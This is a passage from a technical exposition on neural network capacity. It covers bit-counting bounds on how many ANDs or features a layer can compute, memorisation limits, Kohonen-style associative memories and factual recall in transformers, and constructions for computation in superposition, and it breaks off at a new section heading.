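In the abstract of the ICLR version of their paper, Adler and Shavit state the requirement as a number of parameters, which they call "a good estimator of the number of features a neural network computes". Their proof counts bits, so the requirement in parameters depends on the assumption that each weight holds a constant number of bits.

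### Whether the order of the outputs counts

Of the 25.6 million bits in the example, about 18.5 million specify only the order of the outputs. If the network has to compute the right set of ANDs but can output them in any order, 7.1 million bits are enough. At 2 bits per weight, the matrix would be about 1,900 wide instead of 3,600.

In a transformer, the "order" corresponds to which direction of the residual stream each feature gets. If the later layers are fixed, they read each feature from a particular direction, and the earlier weights have to put it there. But training also adjusts the later layers. If two features swapped directions and the later weights changed to match, the model would make the same predictions. The ordered count therefore seems right for a single layer between fixed neighbours, but too strict for a whole model. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds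 depend on ordered outputs and may overstate the limit for tasks where order doesn't matter.

If the order of the ANDs doesn't matter, the logarithm can also disappear from the limit. The number of bits is at least $F \log_2(K/F)$, so each AND takes fewer bits when there are fewer pairs to choose from. A million ANDs of 2,000 inputs use about half of the 1,999,000 pairs, and specifying them takes 2 million bits, or 2 bits for each AND. If $F$ is always a fixed share of the pairs, the limit is of order $d^2$ with no logarithm.

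### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks make mistakes, which could undermine the count. If a network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs, one setting of the weights can serve for two functions that differ only on those inputs. In the extreme case where all the functions in a family differ on just one input, a network with no adjustable weights could always give the same answer on that input and be right on all the others.

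Adler and Shavit deal with this by counting only functions that differ from each other on many inputs. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a set of test inputs, and any two of the chosen functions differ on more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$. With 100 test inputs and up to 10 mistakes, for instance, any two functions differ on at least 21 inputs. The outputs Bob observes then differ from Alice's function on at most 10 inputs and from every other chosen function on at least 11, so he can recover the message by picking the nearest function. Error-correcting codes likewise use only code words that are far apart, so that a receiver can correct a few wrong symbols.

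For the ANDs, Adler and Shavit fix $F$ pairs and consider only the orders in which they could appear. Each pair has one test input, with its two features on and all others off. Exactly one output should be on for each test input, and the order determines which. They then choose orders one at a time, discarding those too close to each choice. They can choose at least $((1-2\varepsilon)F)!$ orders this way. With a million ANDs and an error rate of 10 per cent, distinguishing these orders takes 14.5 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for all the orders of an error-free network. The requirement stays of order $F\log F$ for any fixed error rate below one half.

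Random mistakes weaken the bound even less. If a network gives the wrong answer with probability below one half each time it runs, Bob can run it repeatedly and take the most common answer, so the bound for error-free networks still holds.

Shi and colleagues point out that the choice of test inputs matters. There are 49,995,000 inputs with exactly two features on, and only 2 per cent of them turn on one of the million ANDs. A network that always outputs "nothing is on" would be right on the other 98 per cent without using any weights. The features people look for in language models are mostly rare too, so error rates have to be measured on inputs where those features occur. A model's average accuracy over ordinary text is a poor measure of how many of them it computes.

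If errors are allowed and the order is irrelevant, Adler and Shavit can guarantee much less. Their proof gives about 0.18 bits for each AND, provided the error rate is below one eighth and the ANDs use at most half of the pairs. The total is still proportional to $F$, but the constant is probably far too low because the proof relies on fairly loose estimates.

| What the network must compute | Bits guaranteed necessary | Width of one matrix at 2 bits per weight |
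|---|---|---|
| A million ANDs in a given order, no errors | 25.6 million | 3,600 |
| The same, with 10 per cent errors on the test inputs | 14.5 million | 2,700 |
| A million ANDs in any order, no errors | 7.1 million | 1,900 |
| The same, with errors below one eighth | 0.18 million | 300 |

So the limit's growth with the square of the width is fairly robust, but the constant in front of the square isn't. Increasing the width from 300 to 3,600 multiplies the number of weights by 144.

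### Depth

Each matrix adds bits, so the limit on features is proportional to the depth, apart from the logarithm. One square matrix of width 8,192 holds 134 million bits at 2 bits per weight, enough for about 6.3 million features by the ordered count. A full transformer layer has the equivalent of twelve such matrices, which raises the limit to about 66 million, close to the 67 million features in the earlier example of a crowded layer. If each weight held its full 16 bits, the limit for the same layer would be about 470 million.

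The residual stream carries features from each layer to later ones, so the features present at layer 50 may come from the weights of all fifty layers. A bound based on one layer's weights is too low for them. The square of the width limits how many features a single layer can add to the stream, but a dictionary of that layer's activations also has to cover the features added by earlier layers.

The depth of real models isn't constant either. From GPT-2 small to GPT-3, the width grew by a factor of 16 and the number of layers by a factor of 8. The number of parameters in the layers grew by a factor of 2,048, while the square of the width grew by a factor of 256, so $P$ grew like $d^{2.75}$. If depth instead grew with the logarithm of width, as in the forum exchange, that logarithm would cancel the one in the count, and the limit on features would be of order $d^2$.

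Depth matters in this argument only because it adds weights. Running the same layer ten times makes a model ten times deeper but adds no bits, so the limit stays the same. The extra weights in a mixture-of-experts model do raise its limit.

### Why the unit is bits

The number of parameters is a good substitute for the number of bits only if each weight holds a limited amount of information. Mathematicians have studied what happens without this limit in a related problem, memorisation, where a network must be built to give the right label for each of $N$ data points, whatever the labels are. With two possible labels there are $2^N$ ways to assign them, so by the counting argument the weights must hold at least $N$ bits.

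Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about $\sqrt N$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can memorise the labels of $N$ points if the points are not too close together. A million labels would then need only about a thousand parameters. This works because a weight can have many digits and so store many labels. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 fit into the binary fraction 0.1011, or 0.6875 in decimal. Doubling it gives 1.375, whose whole part is the first label. Removing the whole part and doubling again gives 0.75, so the second label is 0. Repeating this twice more gives 1.5 and 1, so the last two labels are both 1.

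Their network uses this trick on a large scale. It first projects the points onto a line and divides the line into roughly $\sqrt N$ intervals with about $\sqrt N$ points each. For each interval, the weights contain two long numbers, one listing the positions of its points and the other their labels. Given an input, the network finds its interval and retrieves the two numbers. It then unpacks them a few digits at a time until a position matches the input, and outputs the corresponding label. The network is only 12 neurons wide but has about $\sqrt N$ layers, because the unpacking takes many steps.

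This result doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the long weights hold all the bits that the count requires. Vardi and colleagues prove that memorising $N$ points with $N^{1-a}$ parameters, for any $a$ between 0 and one half, requires about $N^a$ bits per weight, so the total is always about $N$ bits. For a million points, the network could use a million weights of about one bit, 32,000 weights of about 32 bits, or a thousand weights of about a thousand bits (again ignoring logarithms and constants).

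Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out how width and depth trade off when the weights can have unlimited precision. Their networks of width $d$ and depth $L$ memorise order $d^2L^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors, so depth counts as much as width. For example, a network of width 10 and depth 100 can memorise about as many points as one of width 100 and depth 10. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the parameter count limits this to order $d^2L$. The extra factor of $L$ comes from using weights with many bits, which the network decodes over many layers.

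The advantage also depends on how far apart the points are. If points can be so close that telling them apart takes a number of digits proportional to $N$, a network needs a number of parameters proportional to $N$ even with unlimited precision. In that case $d^2L$, the same combination of width and depth as in the fixed-precision count, must be at least of order $N$.

At fixed depth, unlimited precision does little to raise the limit, because a shallow ReLU network has too few layers to extract the extra information stored in its weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) bounds a network's VC dimension, the largest number of points for which it can produce every pattern of yes-or-no labels. For a network with $P$ parameters, $L$ layers, and ReLUs or similar activation functions, this number is at most a constant times $P L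 \log P$, however precise the weights are. If the depth is constant and $P$ is of order $d^2$, where $d$ is the width, the bound is of order $d^2 \log d$.

These theorems apply only loosely to language models. They concern arbitrary labels on data points, and Adler and Shavit note that bounds for memorisation don't apply directly to ANDs, which can't produce arbitrary relations between input and output. Attention also isn't piecewise linear. In practice, language models don't seem able to use the precision loophole. Developers usually store trained weights in 16 bits or fewer, so a weight can't hold a thousand labels, and training would have to find the exact digits of any weight that did. But because a parameter's capacity depends on its precision, a statement like "one feature per ten parameters" makes sense only with a stated number of bits per parameter.

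### Regular features are exempt

The count applies only to features that could have been different. In the example, the network had to be able to compute *any* million of the 50 million ANDs. If the task is always to compute all 49,995,000 of them in a fixed order, the family has only one member, and $\log_2 1 = 0$. The theorem would then require no bits, even though the network would compute about fifty times as many features.

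Networks can exploit this, at least in principle. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise ANDs of $m$ inputs readable, with the inputs in superposition, at a width of order $\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about $m^2/2$ ANDs, so their number grows as the fourth power of the width. This is well above $d^2/\log d$ but consistent with the theorem, because the network computes the AND of every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute.

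*The Ball and the Box* (2026) also examines how wide a vector must be for all pairwise products of the features stored in it to be read out. It counts only the vector's width, not the readout units, of which there is one per product. With 10,000 inputs there would be about 50 million of these units, many more than any real layer has. But the probe for a pair is the sum of the probes for its two features, so describing the units takes few bits even though building them takes many neurons. When features are regular in this way, a limit on bits can differ greatly from a limit on neurons.

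In an intermediate case, a network computes all the ANDs within some chosen half of the 10,000 inputs. Specifying the half takes at most 10,000 bits, one for each input, and this selects about 12.5 million ANDs. Each AND therefore takes less than a thousandth of a bit to specify, compared with 7 bits for each arbitrary one.

Many features of language could be regular in this way. "This word, inside a quotation" makes sense for every word in the vocabulary, and one mechanism could produce the whole set. No rule implies that Paris is the capital of France, so a model has to store that fact. The limit applies fully to arbitrary features like this and hardly at all to regular ones, and nobody knows the proportions in a real model. Even for a regular set, the weights must store much more information if the model *uses* an arbitrary part of it. If later layers respond to only a million of the 50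 million ANDs, chosen without a pattern, their weights have to contain the 7.1 million bits that specify the selection.

Adler and Shavit note that their theorem gives no bound for any particular function, and a trained language model computes just one. They suggest extending the result by considering different shuffles of a training text of $r$ words. If training on sufficiently different shuffles always gave models that differ on many inputs, the architecture could compute about $r!$ distinct functions, and its weights would need order $r \log r$ bits. They have not proved that this condition holds.

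The condition can't hold for large models. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and distinguishing all the possible orders of that many tokens takes about $10^{13}$ bits. Its 175 billion weights hold only $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ bits at 16 bits each, so many very different shuffles would have to give the same weights. The proposal might work for texts that are short relative to the model, but it would then describe how models memorise noise and reveal little about the features they learn from ordinary text.

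The same gap affects Adler and Shavit's practical conclusion that the theorem limits how far developers can compress a model by removing weights, storing them in fewer bits, or training a smaller copy. This is true if the smaller model must still be able to compute every function in the family, but Shi and colleagues object that someone would have to show that a real model's task meets this condition. A model whose features are mostly regular could shrink much further without losing any of them.

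### Width or parameter count

The theorem limits features by bits, and width enters only because a square matrix has $d^2$ entries. Evidence from real models also suggests that the number of parameters matters more than width. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depends only weakly on a model's shape if $P$ stays the same. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The two models' layers have similar numbers of parameters, 1.32 and 1.47 billion, but $d^2$ is about seven times as large for the wide model. If $d^2$ alone limited the number of useful features, one would expect the wide model to do much better.

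This evidence is indirect, because equal losses don't prove equal numbers of features. But it strengthens the suspicion that the $1/d$ law of Liu and colleagues partly reflects the number of parameters, not just the width.

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that the weak effect of shape creates a problem for the theory of superposition. Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters, training data and loss. Model B is twice as wide as Model A but has a quarter of the layers, so it has half as many stream coordinates in total. If both models learned the same features and spread each one evenly over their layers, Model B would have to fit twice as many features per coordinate. According to compressed sensing, tighter packing requires sparser features, which occur less often. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which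 is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition within layers doesn't fully explain how models represent features, or the two models didn't learn the same features.

The second option isn't very surprising, since small networks trained on the same arithmetic task can learn different algorithms. But the contradiction depends on two assumptions that may well be false. The first is that Model A is close to the limit of what its layers can represent. The second is that Model B, with four times as many features per layer, also has about four times as many active at once. By the sparse-recovery formula, Model B would then need about four times Model A's width, but it has only twice. If Model A had enough room to spare, Model B could still represent all its features.

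The argument also depends on each feature being in only one layer. If the residual stream carries nearly all the features through nearly all the layers, each layer of both models holds roughly the same features. Model B then has twice as many coordinates for them as Model A, so it is *less* crowded.

Katta suggests, as a crude fix, putting the square of the width into the compressed-sensing formula, but warns that this would require a completely new compression scheme. Under the counting argument, no such scheme is needed, because the square comes from the weights that compute the features, and a layer can represent that many features by ordinary superposition if few enough are active at once. Width separately limits $k$, the number of active features, so two models with equal $P$ but different widths could compute the same number of features and still differ in how many they can use on the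 same token.

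## How one weight matrix stores more associations than it has rows

The counting argument gives an upper limit but doesn't show that any network gets near it. A single square matrix does get near it for one kind of task, matching subjects with answers, such as countries with their capitals. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen described a simple method for doing this, called "correlation matrix memory".

### Signal and noise

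Give each of $N$ subjects a random vector $v_i$ with $d$ coordinates and length 1, and give its answer another random vector $u_i$. The outer product $u_i v_i^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that turns $v_i$ into $u_i$, because $v_i \cdot v_i = 1$. Kohonen's memory is the sum of these matrices over all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i v_i^\top .$$

To look up subject $i$, multiply its vector by $W$:

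$$W v_i = u_i + \sum_{k \neq i} (v_k \cdot v_i)\, u_k .$$

The result is the right answer's vector plus a small amount of every other answer's vector. The prediction is the answer, out of all $N$, whose vector has the largest dot product with this result.

The right answer scores about 1. The score of a wrong answer $j$ is a sum of about $N$ products of the form $(u_j \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot v_i)$. Both factors are overlaps between random vectors, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so each product has a typical size of $1/d$. The signs are random, so the sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N / d$. (In two of the terms one factor equals 1, but they matter little once $N$ is well above $d$.)

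Recall fails if even one wrong answer beats the right one. The highest of $N$ normally distributed scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above zero, so recall works as long as

$$\frac{\sqrt N}{d}\sqrt{2 \ln N} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N < \frac{d^2}{2 \ln N}.$$

For $d = 1{,}000$ this gives about 46,500 pairs. The wrong scores then have a standard deviation of 0.216, and the highest should be about 4.64 standard deviations above the mean, at 1.0. Exactly orthogonal vectors would produce no noise, but a 1,000-dimensional space holds only 1,000 of them.

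### Why the reader has to choose from a list

With 46,500 pairs, the matrix's output vector looks almost nothing like the right answer, because the unwanted terms add up to a vector of length 6.8, while the right answer has length 1. The reader can still usually find the answer because the unwanted vector is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so only a small part of it points along any one answer vector.

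If the output had to *equal* the right answer, the matrix could store only about $d$ pairs. In 1,000 dimensions, the vector of the 1,001st subject is a weighted sum of the first thousand. A linear map must therefore send it to the same weighted sum of their answers, which will not be the right answer. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that choosing the answer from a fixed list raises the capacity from order $d$ to order $d^2$. Language models choose this way when they pick the next token from a vocabulary.

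Requiring the right answer only to rank near the top also removes the logarithm, and this may be enough if later layers refine the choice. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If the right answer must rank in the top 1 per cent, a matrix can store $0.123\,d^2$ pairs and meet that requirement for nearly every subject. At $d = 1{,}000$ that is about 123,000 pairs, but the right answer could be anywhere among the best 1,230.

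### A typical pair and every pair

The limit of 46,500 applies to a typical pair. The score of the right answer also varies, with the same standard deviation of $\sqrt N/d$, so some right answers score well below 1. By the normal approximation, the plain sum of outer products recalls about 98 per cent of 25,000 pairs at $d = 1{,}000$, but a little over 60 per cent of 46,500. Barnfield and colleagues show that the sum recalls *every* pair only if $d^2$ exceeds about $8N \ln N$, which allows about 13,000 pairs at this width.

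Other matrices do better. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for random vectors and large $d$, there is a matrix that recalls every pair whenever $d^2$ exceeds $2N\ln N$ by a fixed percentage. Their construction uses most of the coordinates for the plain sum and reserves a small share for corrections. It then finds the subjects whose right answer loses or wins only narrowly, and adds outer products for those subjects in the reserved coordinates.

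They also prove that no matrix works below this threshold. For answer $i$ to beat answer $j$ for subject $i$, a certain weighted sum of the entries of $W$ must be positive. When there are too many pairs, one can multiply these sums by positive numbers and add them so that every entry of $W$ cancels. The total would then have to be both zero and positive, which is impossible.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) independently reaches the same threshold, using methods from statistical physics on a simplified version of the problem in which each subject has its own list of answers. The paper also gives a rough argument for the logarithm. A random matrix ranks the right answer first for a given subject with probability $1/N$, so it gets all $N$ right with probability $N^{-N} = e^{-N \ln N}$. The matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers to overcome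 these odds, so $N\ln N$ can grow in proportion to $d^2$. In this account, the best matrices outperform the plain sum by making the right answers' scores less variable, so that each is just above the highest wrong score.

These thresholds are exact only as $d$ goes to infinity, and real matrices approach them slowly as $d$ grows. In both papers, trained matrices of moderate size stored more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that replaces $2 \ln N$ with $2\ln N - 3 \ln\ln N$, and it fits their simulations well. At $d = 1{,}000$ it would raise the limit to about 67,000 pairs.

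This simple mechanism comes within a factor of about three of the counting limit. Specifying which of 46,500 answers belongs to which subject takes about 654,000 bits, or 0.65 bits for each of the million weights, compared with the 2 bits per weight assumed in the previous section's examples. Nichani and colleagues prove that a version of the plain sum still works with rounded weights, using a number of bits per weight that grows only with logarithms.

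### Hopfield networks and perceptrons

The best-known memory of this type has a much smaller capacity. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of two-state units that stores whole patterns. Its weights are also a sum of outer products, but each pattern is paired with itself. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, its units update each other until they settle, ideally on the original. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a network of $d$ units can store about $0.14d$ random patterns, or about 140 patterns for 1,000 units.

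The network stores far fewer patterns than the linear memory's 46,500 pairs, but it has to reproduce all 1,000 units of each pattern. Its 140 patterns contain 140,000 bits in total. Each pair in the linear memory takes about 14 bits, which gives about 650,000 bits for all the pairs. Measured in bits, both capacities grow like $d^2$, and the linear memory's is about five times larger.

In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible weights could store, regardless of the learning rule. A perceptron is a single unit that answers yes if a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs is positive. It can store at most $2d$ random patterns with random yes-or-no labels, or two per weight. Thomas Cover had found the same limit in 1965 by counting the labellings a perceptron can produce. For example, four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and a line through the origin can produce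 8 of them if no two points lie on the same line through the origin. In general, a perceptron can produce exactly half of the labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. For large $d$, the share drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that number of points.

Gardner's limit also explains why the result for matrices requires different subjects to have different answers. Suppose there are only two answers, yes and no. Then only the difference between their scores matters, and this is the dot product of $v_i$ with a single $d$-dimensional vector, $W^\top(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$. The whole matrix therefore acts as one perceptron and can store only about $2d$ random pairs. At $d = 1{,}000$ that is 2,000 pairs, even though the matrix has a million weights. A single linear matrix can store on the order of $d^2$ facts only when the facts have many different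 answers.

### Factual recall in a transformer

Most facts involve a relation as well as a subject. France, for example, has both a capital and a currency. Nichani and colleagues studied this case with an artificial task in which each text contains one subject token and one relation token among random filler tokens, and the model must predict the answer. They proved that, under some conditions on the model's shape, a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if it has either as many attention parameters or as many MLP parameters as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors.

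The proof for attention alone uses the attention matrices as linear memories. They map "France" to the sum of all answers about France, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Only Paris is in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Besides having enough parameters, the model must be wide enough for these sums to remain readable.

In the proof for the MLP, attention only adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP maps the result to Paris. The MLP's neurons have random input weights, and together they replace each overlap between two inputs with a power of that overlap. An overlap of 0.03 becomes 0.000027 when cubed, while the overlap of an input with itself stays at 1, so other facts interfere much less. With $m$ neurons, the capacity is of order $md$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since $m$ is usually $4d$, the capacity again grows as the square of the width.

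To test this, Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on random facts and searched for the largest set each could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Across all these shapes, the number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. They also trained models of different shapes on a fixed set of 1,024 facts, and found that extra MLP parameters could make up for having fewer attention parameters, and vice versa. The models still needed a minimum number of attention parameters, because the attention heads must pick out the subject and the relation from the filler before the model can look up the fact.

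The parameter counts in these theorems leave out the vectors for the subjects and answers. For 46,500 pairs at $d = 1{,}000$, these vectors contain 93 million numbers, compared with a million in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues justify this by treating the vectors as shared resources that the rest of the network provides. That seems reasonable, since random vectors contain no information about which answer belongs to which subject, and many matrices can use the same ones. But other parts of the network still have to produce 46,500 distinguishable subject vectors before the matrix can retrieve the answers.

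### MLPs built without training

The proof guarantees that this MLP's capacity is within some factor of the best possible, but that factor is a large power of a logarithm, and later constructions are much more efficient. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds an MLP whose first part maps each subject to a version of its answer compressed into far fewer coordinates, which a linear layer then expands. These MLPs needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues.

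Dugan and colleagues also found that capacity depends heavily on how the answer vectors are arranged. For example, if one answer vector points the same way as another but is twice as long, an output equal to the shorter vector gives the longer one a higher score. The best output for choosing the shorter vector points in the opposite direction. They defined a measure of how easily the answers can be separated, and it was a very good predictor of the MLP size needed to store a set of facts, for both trained and constructed MLPs.

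An MLP that stores facts perfectly on its own may still be useless inside a transformer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trace this to the margin, the amount by which the right answer beats its closest rival. Attention never isolates the subject perfectly, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong vector, and a tiny margin doesn't survive the error. For $N$ facts with random vectors, their own construction has a margin of at least

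$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N \ln N}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is the signal and noise of the linear memory again, with $md$ in place of $d^2$. Keeping the margin above a fixed positive value takes a number of parameters of order $N \log N$, which is the best possible order if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The construction itself uses slightly more precise weights, which adds another logarithm to the total number of bits.

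MLPs trained by gradient descent still store facts in fewer parameters than these constructions do. The most efficient construction by Garcia and colleagues needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP that stored the same facts, though at most 3 times as many when both were inside a transformer. The constructions show that the limit set by the square of the width is achievable, but they don't fully explain how training achieves it. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten as a sum over stored examples, much like Kohonen's matrix. Because this works for nearly any MLP, we can't use it to determine whether a particular one learned its facts this way. Their analysis also covers only transformers with a single layer.

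### Stored pairs are not features

These capacities apply to one lookup at a time. If five subjects are active in the same vector, the noise from the five lookups adds up and its standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt 5$. At $d = 1{,}000$, the limit then falls from 46,500 pairs to roughly 10,000.

A stored pair also doesn't need its own direction, since the link between France and Paris exists only in the weights. Nichani and colleagues used a set of 1,024 facts with 32 subjects, 32 relations and 256 possible answers, so 320 directions were enough to express them all.

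## Computing with more features than neurons

A lookup ends once the reader has picked an answer, so small errors in the other readings do no harm. But in a deep network, each layer computes with the previous layer's output, including its errors. This makes it much harder to compute new features from old ones, layer after layer, than to store many features in one layer.

### How interference grows

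Take a layer of width $d = 1{,}000$ that holds $F = 50{,}000$ features in random directions, with $k = 10$ of them active. The interference in one reading is about $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.1$, which is harmless. Now suppose the next layer only has to copy every feature to a new direction. A linear map can do this by reading each feature and writing the result along its new direction. But it also copies the small errors in the 49,990 inactive features, and in each new reading these add up to an error of about

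$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{F}{d}} \approx 0.7 .$$

A second copy multiplies the error by $\sqrt{F/d} \approx 7$ again, making the error five times as large as the signal. This factor is above 1 whenever there are more features than dimensions, so the error will always exceed the signal in a deep enough network unless the network has some way to remove the interference.

A threshold on every reading would remove the interference by setting anything below 0.5 to zero before the errors add up. But each threshold requires a neuron, and a layer of this width has a few thousand at most. The constructions below are all designed to share neurons among many features while still removing the interference.

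The readings must also be accurate enough to compute with. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out that a probe may separate inputs with a feature from those without it by only a tiny margin. They prove that for some pairs of such features, no MLP can make the AND of the two separable, even if the probes are perpendicular. They therefore require every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, which is Garg and colleagues' linear accessibility applied to yes-or-no features.

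### The universal-AND problem

Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni posed universal AND, which has become the standard test problem. A layer receives $m$ yes-or-no features, of which at most $k$ are active, and must make the AND of every pair readable by a linear probe. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise.

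If neurons were free, width would hardly limit this solution. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated how wide the input vector must be when each AND has its own threshold unit. The unit adds the readings of its two features, so without interference it sees 0, 1 or 2, and it answers yes above some cutoff. For a million features in random directions, ten of them active, their formulas give these widths:

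| Requirement | Cutoff at 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong ANDs is close to zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
| Every AND is right on nearly every input | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The two requirements differ because the ANDs share their readings. One bad reading of a feature can make many of the ANDs that contain it wrong, so errors are concentrated on a few inputs. If one input in a thousand causes 5,000 errors and the rest cause none, the average is five errors per input. The best cutoff is above 1.5 because far more pairs have one active feature (about ten million here) than two (45), and the larger group needs a wider margin for extreme readings.

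In the limit where $k$ is tiny compared with $m$, the four widths become 16, 4, 8 and 2 times $k \ln m$, reading along the rows. The choice of requirement and cutoff then changes the width by up to a factor of eight, but in the example by less than a factor of two. The formulas are exact only in the limit, so the widths in the table are approximate. A couple of thousand dimensions are still enough for the ANDs of a million features, but the layer would also need 500 billion threshold units.

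Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni reduced the number of neurons by using each one for many pairs. Hänni and colleagues detail the construction, in which every neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of $-1$, so it activates only if at least two inputs in its subset are active. A probe reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons whose subsets include both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with probability 5 per cent. About 25 neurons then read both "French" and "a bracket is open". If both features are on, all 25 neurons output at least 1. If "French" and one unrelated feature are on but "a bracket is open" is off, each of the 25 neurons is on only if it also reads the unrelated feature, which has a 5 per cent chance. The probe then outputs about 0.05 instead of 0. With nine unrelated features on, this error rises to about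 0.45, which is too close to 0.5.

Sparser connections would reduce this error, but fewer neurons would then connect to both features, so the layer has to grow to compensate. Cutting the connection probability to 1 per cent while keeping 25 neurons per pair takes 250,000 neurons. The error therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The number of inputs $m$ doesn't affect the average error. More inputs only make it more likely that some pair has an unusually large error, so the necessary width grows only as a power of $\log m$.

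Adler and Shavit note that this falls below their lower limit, and they attribute it to an easier problem, in which each input has its own coordinate and each output has its own reading. The limit also doesn't apply to the ANDs of all pairs, because they form a regular set.

### Inputs in superposition, and error correction

In a real model the inputs would also be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by having each neuron read its subset of features through their directions. The width this requires is $m^{2/3}$ in their abstract but $\sqrt m$ in the theorem in the body, ignoring logarithms in both cases. A rough estimate supports the abstract's figure for this construction. A neuron connected to each feature with probability $p$ adds up about $pm$ readings, each with an error of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so its total error is about $\sqrt{pmk/d}$. Since $p$ is about $1/\sqrt d$,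 the error stays small only if $m$ is well below $d^{1.5}$, or equivalently if $d$ is well above $m^{2/3}$.

Error correction then makes deep networks possible. It works for yes-or-no features because a reading of 0.1 must have been a 0 and a reading of 0.9 must have been a 1. With extra layers that only clean up such readings, a network of width $d$ can emulate a logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer, again ignoring logarithms, and a depth of any power of $d$. If constants are also ignored and only a few gates are on at a time, a width of 1,000 would allow about 32,000 gates per layer, which is far more than the number of neurons but well short of $d^2$, a million.

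Hänni and colleagues also prove that an untrained layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable if it is wide enough. For each pair, the probe gives a positive weight to neurons that respond to both features with the same sign and a negative weight to the rest. They take this as evidence that real networks may well use such computations. The result also seems to be a reason for caution when counting features with probes. Even if a probe can read "French and a bracket is open" from a layer, training need not have put that feature there, and later layers may never use it.

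### One AND gate, step by step

Adler and Shavit address a harder problem, in which the network must compute a chosen list of $F$ ANDs with both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. Their network has a width of order $\sqrt F \log F$ and a constant number of layers. Their lower limit on the width is of order $\sqrt{F \log F}$, so the construction is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log F}$ of the best possible. For a million ANDs, $\sqrt F \log F$ is about 14,000 with natural logarithms, though the actual width also depends on constants that could be large.

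The simplest case is an AND whose two inputs appear in no other AND, such as "the text is French and a bracket is open".

1. Compress. Each input feature gets a random pattern of neurons, say ten of them. The layer holds the sum of the patterns of all active features, so "French" adds 1 to each of its ten neurons.
2. Decompress. To read a feature, the network averages the neurons in its pattern. "French" reads about 1. An inactive feature that shares one of its ten neurons with "French" reads 0.1.
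3. Send both inputs to one output channel. The AND gets a fresh random pattern, and the network writes the readings of both inputs onto it. Each neuron in this channel then holds about 2 if both features are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is. A bias of $-1$ turns these values into 1, 0 and $-1$, and the ReLU leaves a positive value only in the first case.
4. Average, compress again and threshold. Other channels overlap with this one, so a neuron that should hold 0 may hold 0.2. The network averages over the channel, which dilutes such errors, and writes the result onto a new pattern for the next layer. A few more biases and ReLUs then push everything below one half to 0 and everything near 1 to 1.

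In the second step, reading and writing are both linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices together in advance. The network then applies a single $d \times d$ matrix and never computes the $m$ separate readings, one per input, that would defeat the purpose.

This works less well for an input that appears in many ANDs, because the network would have to write it into many channels, where it would cause interference. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input heavy if it appears in more than $F^{1/4}$ outputs, which is about 32 for a million ANDs, and light otherwise. Pairs of light inputs get output channels. For pairs of heavy inputs, they use a method closer to the universal-AND construction, in which each input has one reusable pattern and the overlap of two patterns serves as the AND of their inputs. Mixed pairs require a further division and a special gate that detects two active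 heavy inputs.

All of this assumes at most two active inputs. For $k$ active inputs, the width grows by a further factor of order $k\,2^k \log m$. The factor $k\,2^k$ is 8 for two active features, 10,240 for ten and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for fifty, so the guarantee would be useless for the earlier example of a layer with about fifty active features. Adler and Shavit list this exponential growth as a limitation. It is probably a weakness of their error-free construction rather than a requirement of computing with superposed features. Their lower limit has no such factor, and in a construction that tolerates some noise, the factor is only a power of $k$.

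### Many small networks inside a large one

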